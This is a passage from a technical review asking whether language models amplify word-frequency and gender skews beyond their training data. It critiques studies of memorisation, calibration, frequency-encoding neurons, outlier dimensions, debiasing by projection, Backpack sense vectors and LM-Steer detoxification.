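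The pattern held under different sampling settings and longer training. Choosing only among the most probable tokens, or lowering the temperature, increased the amount of copied text. Doubling the number of passes through the data roughly tripled copying however many copies of a text the data contained, so longer training didn't make copying rates more proportional to the number of copies.

There is also direct evidence that repetition in the data causes the copying. Kandpal and colleagues compared two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained on the web corpus C4 and the other on C4 without its repeated passages. In a million samples from each, the first model copied 1,427,212 distinct 400-character passages from its training data and the second copied 68,090, a 21-fold difference. The researchers didn't examine the models' vectors. A long passage has no output vector of its own, so whatever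 makes a model favour it must be spread over many weights.

### Rare sentences and rare contexts

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so it is hard to tell whether a model assigns too little probability to rare ones. LeBrun and colleagues avoided this problem by creating a language whose probabilities they could calculate. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences and treated its output as the language. Then they trained new models on a million sentences from this language and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 others.

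The new models gave most sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was greater for rarer sentences. Some shortfall is inevitable, because the average shortfall in log probability is the KL divergence, which is positive for any imperfect model, but that doesn't explain the difference between rare and common sentences. Length explains part of the difference, because rare sentences are usually longer and errors add up from token to token. But LeBrun and colleagues found that long sentences had a larger shortfall than the average error per token would produce.

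The missing probability had gone to garbled sentences, not common ones. The researchers randomly changed each test sentence up to 30 times by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, and the model gave the garbled versions too much probability. Its distribution was therefore too flat, which agrees with the drift towards unusual text that Braverman et al. and Cao et al. found.

With 30 million training sentences instead of one million, the shortfall shrank but then levelled off. A model that saw the same million sentences repeatedly matched those sentences' true probabilities almost exactly after about five passes, even for the rarest ones. Matching the training data therefore doesn't guarantee the right probabilities for new text.

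These results concern rare sentences, which can consist entirely of common words, so they don't show that models underuse rare words. LeBrun and colleagues also note that their artificial language probably has less structure than a real one.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, Kapatsinski (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on an artificial language in which every string ends in A or B. The tokens before the ending form 110 contexts, a few common and most rare. The contexts fall into two groups, and those in the same group tend to have similar endings. Compared with its predictions after common contexts, the model's predictions after rare ones were further from the endings seen with that context in training and closer to the group average.

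This is sensible. If a context occurs three times and A follows each time, the estimate from that context alone is 100%. If A follows similar contexts only 60% of the time, a figure between 60% and 100% is a better guess. Kapatsinski knew the true probabilities, and the model came closest to them after about 11 passes through the data. With further training, its predictions moved closer to the observed frequencies in each context and further from the true probabilities. A model whose predictions for a rare word or context differ from the raw counts may therefore be correcting for chance, and its vectors are not necessarily at fault.

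### Answers grouped by meaning

Counting exact strings misses cases where a model says the same thing in different words. Nakkiran and colleagues avoided this in their calibration tests by grouping answers according to meaning. They tested over 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style, with models of up to 72 billion parameters.

Their figures for Mistral-7B (version 0.3) on competition mathematics are typical. When the base model, trained only to predict text, answered directly, its calibration error was about 0.02, meaning that its confidence and accuracy differed by about two percentage points. The error was between 0.115 and 0.211 when the base model reasoned in writing first, or when a version with further training answered in any style.

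The two failures have different causes. Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. On school mathematics, the most common of 50 answers was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of them. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can match its confidence to its accuracy only if it can predict its own answer before it starts writing, and that reasoning makes this hard. To test this, they trained small add-ons to predict a model's answers from the question alone. Where an add-on predicted the answers well, the model was better calibrated.

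Models with later training were usually overconfident: they gave their most common answer more often than it was correct. This is a form of amplification, but relative to accuracy rather than to the training data. The three Mistral versions described earlier suggest that preference training is the cause.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares models' perplexity on human dialogue with their perplexity on their own output. The two were nearly equal for base models, but models trained to follow instructions had very low perplexity on their own output and much higher perplexity on human text, so their output was far less varied than human text. Equal perplexities don't prove that a base model has the right frequencies, because its probabilities can be spread about as widely as they should be and still be too high for the wrong words.

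Nakkiran and colleagues assume that the training corpus is varied enough to include questions like theirs, and expect worse results on questions that invite common misconceptions.

### What a fair comparison needs

The prompts have to match the training passages used as the reference, in both what they mention and what they leave out. The simplest way is to cut real passages short, have the model continue them, and compare its continuations with the originals. Held-out passages from the same sources are better, because the model can't have memorised them. Short continuations are also safer than long ones, because a model's text drifts away from human text as it goes on.

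The model should sample at a temperature of 1, because greedy decoding and lower temperatures amplify skews even when the model itself has no fault. Mahapatra used 0.7, which would exaggerate some features even with matched prompts. Reading the next-token probabilities directly avoids this distortion and removes sampling error, but it works only when a single token, such as "he" or "she", is enough to identify the feature being measured.

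These comparisons require knowing what the model was trained on. Mahapatra used the Pile as a stand-in for the undisclosed training data of Llama, GPT and Claude models, so a difference could come from the model or from using the wrong corpus. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) instead counts sequences of one to five words in the corpus that each model actually trained on. But it reports correlations between the models' log probabilities and those implied by the counts, and these can miss amplification. If a model squared every probability in a context and rescaled the results to sum to 100%, an 80/20 split would become 94/6, but the log probabilities would still correlate perfectly with the originals in that context.

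The reference also needs to be based on enough passages. If "she" follows 8 of 10 matching passages, the estimate is 80% with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 13 percentage points. If a model writes "she" 90% of the time, chance could easily explain the difference. With 1,600 passages, the standard error is one point, and the same difference would be clear evidence of amplification. Generating more text from the model doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the reference. Adding less similar passages does, but it reintroduces the kind of mismatch that inflated the first Stable Diffusion result.

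## Removing the parts of a model that encode word frequency

Comparing a model with its corpus can reveal a skew, but not which part of the model produces it. Researchers have therefore looked for the parts that make common words likely and removed them to see how the predictions change. If common words become less likely when a part is removed, that part was raising their probability. It wasn't necessarily raising it too much, because a model has to favour common words to some extent to match its data. Showing an excess would require weakening the part slightly and finding that the outputs come closer to the reference frequency.

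### The bias in the final normalisation step

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) reported an early result of this kind in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*. They studied GPT-2 and BERT, an older transformer that fills in masked words using the text on both sides.

Just before GPT-2 scores the tokens, it normalises the final hidden state. It subtracts the mean from each number in the state, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies each result by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. This bias is the vector c from the example with "mat", "sofa" and "moon", and it adds an amount to each token's logit that doesn't depend on the text.

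The fixed amount tends to be larger for common tokens. Its rank correlation with corpus frequency is 0.78 in GPT-2 small and between 0.43 and 0.70 in the three larger versions. The bias therefore points roughly along a frequency direction.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran the models on 5,000 texts, averaged the predicted probabilities over all positions, and computed the KL divergence between this average and the corpus frequencies. They then removed the bias and repeated the procedure.

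| Model | KL divergence with the bias | Without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| BERT base | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| BERT large | 0.21 | 0.39 |

Removing the bias made rare words more likely and common words less likely. Perplexity on human text rose from 19.4 to 65.9 in GPT-2 small, but only from 11.4 to 12.1 in GPT-2 XL. The larger models must encode most of their frequency information somewhere else.

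BERT also has a separate bias for each token, which would be the obvious place to store word frequency. Removing it from the base model raised the divergence only from 0.20 to 0.23. This agrees with Meister and colleagues' translation models, in which a bias of that kind hardly moved from zero during training. (The divergence of 0.14 in the intact GPT-2 models isn't good evidence of a skew, because 5,000 texts won't have exactly the word frequencies of the whole corpus.)

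Further training can also change the frequency information. After Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine learning papers, the fixed amounts' correlation with word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. Their correlation with word frequency in the original corpus fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.73.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on proportion, in which they weakened the bias instead of removing it. They multiplied it by a factor between 0 and 1 while GPT-2 generated text using top-p sampling, which at each step keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Halving the bias in GPT-2 large made the text more varied with almost no loss of quality. The share of two-word sequences that were distinct rose from 30% to 36%. MAUVE, a score for how closely generated text resembles human text,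 went from 0.90 to 0.91, and perplexity rose only from 12.7 to 12.9.

The gain in quality from weakening the bias depended on the decoding method, so it does not show that the bias had been too strong. Top-p sampling discards rare tokens, and weakening the bias puts some of them back. With plain sampling, which discards nothing, halving the bias in the same model lowered MAUVE from 0.77 to 0.53.

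Perplexity doesn't depend on the decoding method, and it rose at every reduced setting they report, in all four sizes of GPT-2. Even cutting the bias by 10% in GPT-2 medium raised perplexity from 14.6 to 14.8. If the bias favoured common words too strongly overall, a small cut should have lowered perplexity, so this is fairly direct evidence against a general excess in GPT-2's frequency bias. They didn't try factors above 1, so the bias could still be too weak, and it could be wrong for particular words even if its overall strength is right.

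### Token frequency neurons

Some frequency information is in the neurons of the last layer. Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation, a number that depends on the text, and adds the result to the hidden state. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that raise or lower the scores of all tokens according to how common each token is. They worked mainly with Pythia 410M because its training corpus, the Pile, had been public.

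To build the frequency direction, they took the logarithm of every token's frequency in the Pile and subtracted the average of these logarithms. The result, v, has one number per token, high for common tokens and low for rare ones. Adding a tenth of v to the logits would multiply a token's probability, relative to that of a token a hundred times rarer, by 100^0.1, or about 1.58.

To test a neuron, they fixed its activation at its average and measured how much the loss changed, in either direction, over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the ablation with the frequency direction held fixed. If l is the list of logits before the ablation and l′ the list after it, the adjusted logits are

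l′ + ((l·v − l′·v) / |v|²) × v.

The second term undoes the ablation's change along v and keeps its other effects. If this correction reduces the average change in loss from 0.010 to 0.004, 60% of the neuron's effect on loss went through the frequency direction. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in both GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B for which this share is about 60%, and call them token frequency neurons.

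Token frequency neurons change how far a model's predictions are from corpus frequencies, but other neurons do too. Entropy neurons increase the norm of the hidden state, so the final normalisation shrinks all the logits, much as a higher temperature would. In GPT-2 small, ablating entropy neurons changed the distance from corpus frequencies more than ablating token frequency neurons did. A change in that distance is therefore not enough to show that a part of the model encodes frequency.

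When neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M (neuron 23.417) is more active, the model's predictions move closer to corpus frequencies and the model becomes less certain. Unexpectedly, the neuron's vector points against the frequency direction, so it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model is biased, on average, to predict common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

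This doesn't follow from the measurements. They calculated the KL divergence between corpus frequencies and the model's prediction separately in each context. Adding a small multiple a of v to the logits changes that divergence by approximately

a × (average of v under the model's prediction − average of v under the corpus frequencies).

Suppressing common tokens corresponds to a negative a, so it brings a prediction closer to corpus frequencies whenever the tokens the model predicts in that context are more common than the average token in the corpus. Common tokens are likely in many contexts, so this can happen in a model with perfect probabilities.

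For example, suppose that in half of all contexts a common word comes next 90% of the time and a rare word 10%, while in the other half each comes next 50% of the time. The corpus frequencies are then 70% and 30%. Suppose a neuron is active only in the first half, where it lowers the common word's probability from 95% to the correct 90%. Like neuron 23.417, it suppresses the common word and moves the prediction closer to the corpus frequency, but the complete model predicts the common word exactly as often as it occurs.

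The inference would be stronger if the neuron were equally active everywhere, but there are signs that it isn't. The published plot of its effect covers only positions where the model's first choice was right, and the tokens there are probably more common than average. On passages that repeated earlier text, the neuron's activation rose, and undoing that rise made the model less certain, which is the reverse of the neuron's effect in the plot. The test text also came from C4, whose token frequencies differ from those of the Pile. A direct test would average the model's probabilities for each token over text from the Pile and compare the averages with the token counts.

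### Outlier dimensions

In many large models, a few of the several thousand numbers in the final hidden state are extreme for almost every text. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examines what these outlier dimensions do in eight models with about 8 to 14 billion parameters.

Macocco and colleagues gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia and recorded its most probable next token after each one. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median value was in the top 1%, by size, of all values in the final hidden states. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions, out of 3,584 to 5,120. They then set these dimensions to zero and recorded the predictions again. Each pair of figures in the table gives the results before and after this change.

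| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy | Distinct tokens predicted | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% → 34.3% | 7,504 → 11,116 | 1.35 → 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% → 41.9% | 6,334 → 7,098 | 1.23 → 1.06 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% → 41.8% | 8,034 → 12,030 | 1.26 → 0.86 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% → 41.0% | 8,317 → 13,320 | 1.24 → 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% → 32.2% | 8,171 → 11,233 | 1.22 → 0.95 |
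| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% → 42.5% | 7,911 → 9,026 | 1.34 → 1.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% → 48.0% | 8,229 → 8,539 | 1.30 → 1.26 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4% → 30.2% | 8,029 → 1,821 | 1.27 → 1.72 |

The slope is that of a line fitted to the logarithm of how often the model predicts each token, plotted against the logarithm of the token's frequency in the corpus. At a slope of 1, predictions are proportional to frequency. If one token is ten times as frequent as another in the corpus, the model predicts it about 22 times as often at a slope of 1.35, but only 5.5 times as often at 0.74.

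In the first five models, zeroing the outlier dimensions made the predictions more varied, less tied to common tokens and less accurate. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, so the effect is specific to the outliers.

In the reverse experiment, which kept the outlier dimensions and zeroed everything else, Pythia-12B predicted only 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" 15,272 times in 50,000 passages. With 36 random dimensions kept instead, it predicted about 7,250 different tokens. Accuracy was 4.7% with the outlier dimensions alone and below 0.1% with the random ones. The 4.7% is about what one would expect from always guessing common words, since "the" and "a" together make up 7.5% of the correct answers.

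### A constant push towards common tokens

Macocco and colleagues tested whether the outlier dimensions favour common tokens only in contexts where those tokens fit. They split each logit into the contribution from the outlier dimensions and the contribution from all the others. When Pythia-12B predicts a token that the outliers favour, such as "the", the 36 outlier dimensions add about 5 to its logit, and the other 5,084 dimensions together add a similar amount.

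They then looked at contexts in which the model predicts "States". The outlier dimensions still added about 5 to the logit of "the", and only a little to that of "States". The model predicted "States" because the other dimensions favoured it over "the" by a larger margin. The same happened with other tokens and in the four other models that follow the main pattern. So the outlier dimensions act almost like a constant boost to common tokens, which the rest of the hidden state has to outweigh for the model to predict a rarer one.

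A model needs such a constant to match its training data. Most of the eight models have no bias in the final normalisation step, so they can't store word frequency there, as GPT-2 small does. A number in the hidden state that is nearly the same for every text can serve the same purpose by acting as a bias for each token. The outlier dimensions could therefore be how these models get word frequency right.

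The two findings overlap in models whose final normalisation has a bias. In Pythia-12B, 20 of the 39 unusually large entries in that bias belong to outlier dimensions. The last layer's neurons also contribute, and in Llama-3-8B they seem to be the only source. Zeroing the outliers doesn't remove all the frequency information, because many other dimensions also have output-vector entries that correlate strongly with token frequency.

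The training history of Pythia-12B suggests that a model can overpredict common tokens without outlier dimensions. After 500 training steps, the model had only one outlier dimension, and zeroing it made no difference to accuracy. But the model predicted only 667 different tokens, and it predicted "the", "and" and "of" more often than they actually came next. By step 4,000, it had 38 outlier dimensions and predicted 6,105 different tokens. At that step, zeroing the outlier dimensions reduced accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points at the end of training.

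### Models that break the pattern

Three of the eight models behaved differently. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, zeroing the outlier dimensions had almost no effect on accuracy or slope. These dimensions' contributions to the logits of the tokens they favour add up to roughly zero. With only its outlier dimensions left, OPT-13B predicted the word "I" for 46,181 of the 50,000 passages. Macocco and colleagues think this may just be the model's default output when it has hardly any information.

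Zeroing the outlier dimensions of StableLM-2-12B had the opposite effect, for unknown reasons, and made its predictions more concentrated on common tokens. The number of distinct predictions fell by more than three quarters, and the slope rose from 1.27 to 1.72.

BERT gives a similar result. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, disabled two outlier dimensions in every layer of BERT-base by setting 48 parameters, out of 110 million, to zero. When the altered model filled in masked tokens in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences, it predicted common tokens more often than before and rare tokens less often. RoBERTa, a related model, behaved in much the same way.

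Macocco and colleagues suggest that the results may disagree because the studies used different types of model and defined outliers differently. Where they intervened probably matters too. Macocco and colleagues changed only the final hidden state, after the model had processed the context, whereas Puccetti and colleagues intervened in every layer. In BERT this altered the attention patterns, and accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. A model that can no longer use the context well would tend to predict common words. The BERT result may therefore reflect the loss of context more than the loss of frequency information, although nobody has tested this explanation.

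### Slopes above 1

All eight intact models had slopes between 1.22 and 1.35. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the full Pythia-12B model overpredicts common words. This may be true of the model's first choices, but it isn't evidence that its concept vectors are out of proportion to training frequency.

The main reason is that they counted only the most probable token for each passage, as in greedy decoding. This amplifies skews even when every probability is correct. Leino and colleagues' formula implies that when one class is three times as common as the other, the best possible classifier's choices correspond to a slope of 1.18 if the class averages are two standard deviations apart, and 1.90 if they are one apart. The models' slopes lie between these values, so even a model with perfect probabilities could produce them.

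The corpus frequencies are also only estimates. Macocco and colleagues took them from the Wikipedia collection that supplied the passages, because most of the models' training data aren't public. They are a reasonable guide to which words occur in such passages, but they can't show whether the models' predictions depart from the training data. The counts also cover every token in the collection, while the models only had to predict the first token of a word. And a logarithmic plot can't show tokens that were never predicted, so the only rare tokens on it are those that happened to be predicted at least once. This makes the line flatter, and the three problems won't necessarily cancel out.

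OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B have slopes of 1.34 and 1.30, as steep as those of the other models, even though their outlier dimensions contribute almost nothing to the logits. Something else must make their slopes steep. An obvious candidate is greedy choice, which affects all eight models.

A model's predictions can also get worse as its slope moves closer to 1. Zeroing the outlier dimensions changed Qwen2.5-14B's slope from 1.22 to 0.95, almost exactly proportional, but its accuracy fell by 17.7 percentage points. The median probability it gave to the correct token dropped from about 25% to 4%. Mistral-7B's slope also moved closer to 1, and its predictions got worse. If the outlier dimensions had merely been too strong, one would expect predictions to improve at least somewhat as the slope approached 1.

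Zeroing the outlier dimensions can't settle whether these models represent common tokens too strongly, though, because a boost to those tokens' probabilities that is 10% too strong is still much better than none. Macocco and colleagues could have tested this more directly by scaling the dimensions to, say, 90% or 110% of their values, as in the GPT-2 experiment, and looking for the setting with the lowest loss. They could also have compared each token's average probability with how often it actually came next in the same 50,000 passages.

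### Neurons with a large effect on rare tokens

In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) ablated the neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models one at a time and measured how much the loss on rare tokens changed. They defined rare tokens as the least frequent 15% of the vocabulary, after excluding the very rarest because these behaved erratically.

When they ranked the neurons by influence, influence declined smoothly across most of the ranking, but about 1% of the neurons, which they call rare-token neurons, were above the trend. No such group stood out when they repeated the analysis with common tokens. The rare-token neurons also tended to be active together. In Pythia 2.8B, capturing 95% of the variation in their activity took 72% as many dimensions as there were neurons, compared with 89% for random neurons.

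The group's earlier paper, *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), describes how the neurons start out alike and separate during training into groups with different levels of influence.

We can't tell from these findings whether the models predict rare tokens too often or too seldom. Liu and colleagues averaged the absolute change in loss, so a neuron that makes rare tokens more likely counts the same as one that makes them less likely. The neurons they found may well include token frequency neurons, since any shift along the frequency direction strongly affects the logits of rare tokens, but they don't report a comparison. They also didn't measure how often the models produce rare tokens with and without the neurons they found.

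A later study, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the idea that models use a different mechanism to process rare tokens. In its task, the prompt contains A B C D, some other tokens, and then A B C again, and the model has to copy D from the earlier sequence. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands by frequency in the Pile. For each band, they searched five Pythia models for a circuit, a small set of connections that is enough to do the task.

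A circuit found with tokens from one frequency band generally worked for the other bands too, although the circuits looked different and those for rare tokens were larger. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within a single band also produced different circuits, so much of the apparent specialisation came from the search method.

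The two results can both be true. Bayat Makou and colleagues treated all the neurons in a layer as one component, so they couldn't have detected a group of specialised neurons inside it. Word frequency should also matter little in copying, because the prompt contains the answer. Their result is still a good reason to be cautious about any claim based on which parts of a model are active for rare words if nobody has tested what those parts do.

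### Frequency in the output vectors of newer models

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, looked for frequency information in the output vectors of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Because the models' training data is undisclosed, they took token frequencies from a public corpus, then calculated the hidden state whose logits come closest to the logarithms of those frequencies. A model in this state would give each token a probability close to its frequency in the corpus.

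Wu and colleagues then divided the space of hidden states into singular directions, which are at right angles to each other and can be ranked by how widely the output vectors spread along them. The wider the spread, the more the logits change when a hidden state moves a given distance along that direction. They removed one direction at a time from the calculated hidden state. The logits of the 100 most common tokens changed most when the direction was at either end of the ranking. Removing these directions affected rare and randomly chosen tokens much less.

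Wu and colleagues wanted to improve text embeddings, which are hidden states that search systems use to compare the meaning of texts. The embeddings of ordinary passages pointed towards common tokens with little meaning, and filtering out both ends of the ranking improved scores on a standard benchmark by up to 14.1%. Wu and colleagues describe this as removing an excess of common tokens. They are excessive for comparing meanings, but a hidden state that has to predict the next token should often point towards "the" or a comma. The researchers didn't test whether the filter brings a model's output frequencies closer to those of its training data.

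Removing these directions would probably damage more than frequency information. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied the 5% of directions with the narrowest spread in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. Xu replaced the hidden state's component along these directions with its average over many texts, which preserved any constant push towards common tokens. This changed the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much.

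This is because the model's two leading candidates for the next token often differ along these directions, even though tokens vary little along them across the vocabulary as a whole. For example, after "She poured the milk into the", a small change in the difference between the logits of "cup" and "glass" can reverse the model's choice, while a larger change that raises both logits equally doesn't affect it. Deleting the directions would remove both the constant push and the information that separates the leading candidates, so worse predictions afterwards couldn't be attributed to word frequency alone.

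## Editing the vectors and weights of particular words and concepts

Removing general frequency information changes the probabilities of thousands of words. To test whether one concept's vector skews a model's output, researchers need an edit that leaves the rest of the model unchanged. They first made such edits to static word vectors, which are the same in every context and don't generate text by themselves.

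### Subspace projection

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed using subspace projection to remove gender stereotypes from word vectors. Suppose "man" is (3, 2, 1), "woman" is (−1, −1, 1) and "nurse" is (1, −3, 2).

1. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives (4, 3, 0), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives a gender direction of length one, (0.8, 0.6, 0).
2. The dot product of "nurse" with this direction is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so "nurse" lies on the female side.
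3. Subtracting −1 times the direction from "nurse" gives (1.8, −2.4, 2).

Before the edit, the dot product of "nurse" was −1 with "man" and 4 with "woman". Now it is 2.6 with both.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found the single direction that best summarised the differences within ten word pairs. They didn't project this direction out of the vectors for words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen".

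### The unbiased-corpus theorem

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst proved in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) that under certain conditions projection has the same result as training on a corpus without the association. The theorem covers methods such as SGNS and GloVe, which in effect compress a large table of how strongly each pair of words co-occurs. Each word gets a word vector and a context vector, and the table entry for two words is the dot product of one's word vector with the other's context vector.

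A word is unbiased with respect to "man" and "woman" if its table entries for the two are equal. They are equal when its word vector has a dot product of zero with the difference between the context vectors for "man" and "woman". If every context vector is the same multiple of the corresponding word vector, a dot product of zero with the difference between the two word vectors is enough, and projection makes that dot product zero.

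| Condition | Does it hold in practice? |
|---|---|
| The training method compresses a co-occurrence table | Yes for SGNS and GloVe, no for transformers |
| The vectors reproduce the table without error | No, because they have far fewer dimensions than the table has columns |
| Context vectors are a fixed positive multiple of word vectors | Not exactly. No word could then have a negative entry with itself, but in SGNS a word that appears near itself only as often as chance predicts normally has one |
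| The projection removes the differences of all the chosen pairs | Not in the original method, which removed one direction for ten pairs |
| The vectors keep their original lengths | Not in the original method, which first rescaled them to length one |

Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the chosen pairs, so removing the difference between "man" and "woman" doesn't necessarily remove the difference between "policeman" and "policewoman". The definition of an unbiased corpus also applies to associations that are part of a word's meaning as well as to stereotypes, so in such a corpus "pregnant" would be as closely associated with "man" as with "woman".

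### Gender in the corpus and in the vectors

Ethayarajh and colleagues also used this theory to check whether word vectors are more gendered than the text they were trained on. They measured a vector's gender association as its dot product with the gender direction. The corpus counts determine what this dot product would be if the vectors reproduced the corpus statistics perfectly. The table shows results for SGNS vectors trained on Wikipedia, with negative numbers indicating a female association.

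| Words | Association in the corpus | Association in the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| "nurse" | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| "housekeeper" | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| "doctor" | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| 68 stereotyped words, average size | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 words gendered by definition, average size | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 200 other words, average size | 0.125 | 0.119 |

This is fairly direct evidence that vectors can carry an association out of proportion to its strength in the corpus, at least for some words. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the disproportion to indirect similarity. "Nurse" shares many contexts with other words associated with women, and such words end up closer together when the vectors have limited dimensions.

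The corpus figures depend on two estimated constants. Wrong estimates would rescale the figures for all three groups by about the same factor, so they couldn't explain why the association nearly doubled in one group and stayed the same in another. The choice of words is a bigger concern. The stereotyped words came from analogies that an earlier set of word vectors had produced, and selecting them this way may favour words whose associations such vectors exaggerate.

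### What projection leaves behind and what it damages

Projection removes one direction, but gender can also affect the others. In the example above, suppose "receptionist" is (−1, −2, 2) and "engineer" is (2, −1, −2). Projection turns them into (0.6, −0.8, 2) and (1.2, −1.6, −2). Neither now has a component along the gender direction, but "receptionist" is still close to "nurse" in the third number, and both are still far from "engineer".

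Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that gender associations remained in the vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had edited by projection. They took the 500 most male-associated and 500 most female-associated words and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the original gender associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before projection. A classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before projection. They conclude that projection mostly hides the bias.

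Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that a handful of word pairs doesn't capture everything about gender, so one would expect some gender information to remain in the vectors. This defends the theorem, but they also concede that it guarantees less than a user of the method would want.

Whether the remaining information affects output depends on how the model uses the vectors. The log odds of "he" against "she" are the dot product of the final hidden state with the difference between their output vectors. If the hidden state were a weighted sum of word vectors, projecting that difference out of the word vectors would make the two pronouns equally likely, even if the words still clustered by gender. A transformer passes the vectors through many layers first, and those layers could recover gender from the remaining dimensions, as the classifier did.

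Projection can also destroy valid information. Dev, Li and colleagues (2020) tested a model that judges whether one sentence implies another in *OSCAR*. With ordinary GloVe vectors, the model gave a 97% probability that "A matriarch sold a watch" implies "A woman sold a watch". After projection, it gave 16%. Their alternative rotates the vectors until the directions for gender and occupation are at right angles, and leaves everything outside the plane of those two directions unchanged.

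Exempting the right words from projection reduces the damage, but choosing them is hard. With Bolukbasi and colleagues' list of exempt words, projection kept only 16.5% of strong, legitimate gender analogies but 80.0% of the stereotyped ones. With Ethayarajh and colleagues' automatic rule for choosing the words, it kept 94.9% of the legitimate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones.

### Scaling one component of a word

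*Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model designed so that editing one of a word's vectors has a predictable effect. Each word has 16 fixed vectors, called sense vectors. The final hidden state is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the words so far, and a transformer computes the weights, which are never negative. A sense vector's contribution to a token's logit is therefore its weight times its dot product with the token's output vector. Halving the sense vector halves that contribution in every context, as long as the weight stays the same.

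The largest version has 170 million parameters and uses a 124-million-parameter transformer to compute its weights. It predicts web text about as well as that transformer would on its own, with a perplexity of 20.1, compared with 20.2 for the transformer.

Hewitt and colleagues noticed that for many professions, such as "nurse" and "CEO", sense vector 10 favoured the stereotypical pronoun. They gave the model prompts such as "My CEO said that", divided the probability of the more likely pronoun ("he" or "she") by the probability of the other, and averaged the ratios.

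| Model and edit | Average pronoun ratio |
|---|---|
| Transformer, unedited | 7.02 |
| Transformer, gender direction projected out of the profession's vector | 6.72 |
| Backpack, unedited | 4.34 |
| Backpack, sense vector 10 removed | 2.88 |
| Backpack, sense vector 10 reduced by the best amount for each profession | 2.16 |

If "he" and "she" were the only options, ratios of 4.34, 2.88 and 2.16 would mean probabilities of 81%, 74% and 68% for the more likely pronoun. Projection hardly changed the ordinary transformer's output, as one would expect if later layers can recover gender from other dimensions. Choosing the best fraction to remove for each profession didn't help either.

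Removing sense vector 10 completely still left a ratio of 2.88, so other vectors must contribute to the skew. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) also suggests that gender information may be spread over several sense vectors. (*Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (2025) applies the design to search rankings.)

The experiment is good evidence that a component of a word's vector can affect output probabilities. It isn't evidence that the component was too strong, because Hewitt and colleagues compare the ratios with 1 rather than with the reference frequency. If the training text is as skewed as the unedited model, the edit makes the predictions worse. The pronoun ratios also don't measure how the edit affects other words.

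### Transforming the output vectors

*Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a second method, LM-Steer, which edits the output vectors of all tokens together. It replaces each output vector e with e + εWe, where W is a square matrix learned from labelled text and ε sets the strength of the edit. This adds ε times the dot product of We and the final hidden state h to the token's logit, so the shift depends on both the token and the context.

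To make GPT-2 less toxic, they trained W so that a positive ε fitted harmless comments and a negative ε fitted toxic ones. They then generated 25 short continuations of each harmless prompt and used an automatic classifier to score toxicity. These are their results on development data:

| Strength, in multiples of the default ε | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity of the output | Distinct two-word sequences |
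|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0% | 24.2 | 85% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 24.8 | 84% |
| 5 | 19.8% | 26.4 | 83% |
| 8 | 11.8% | 31.3 | 80% |

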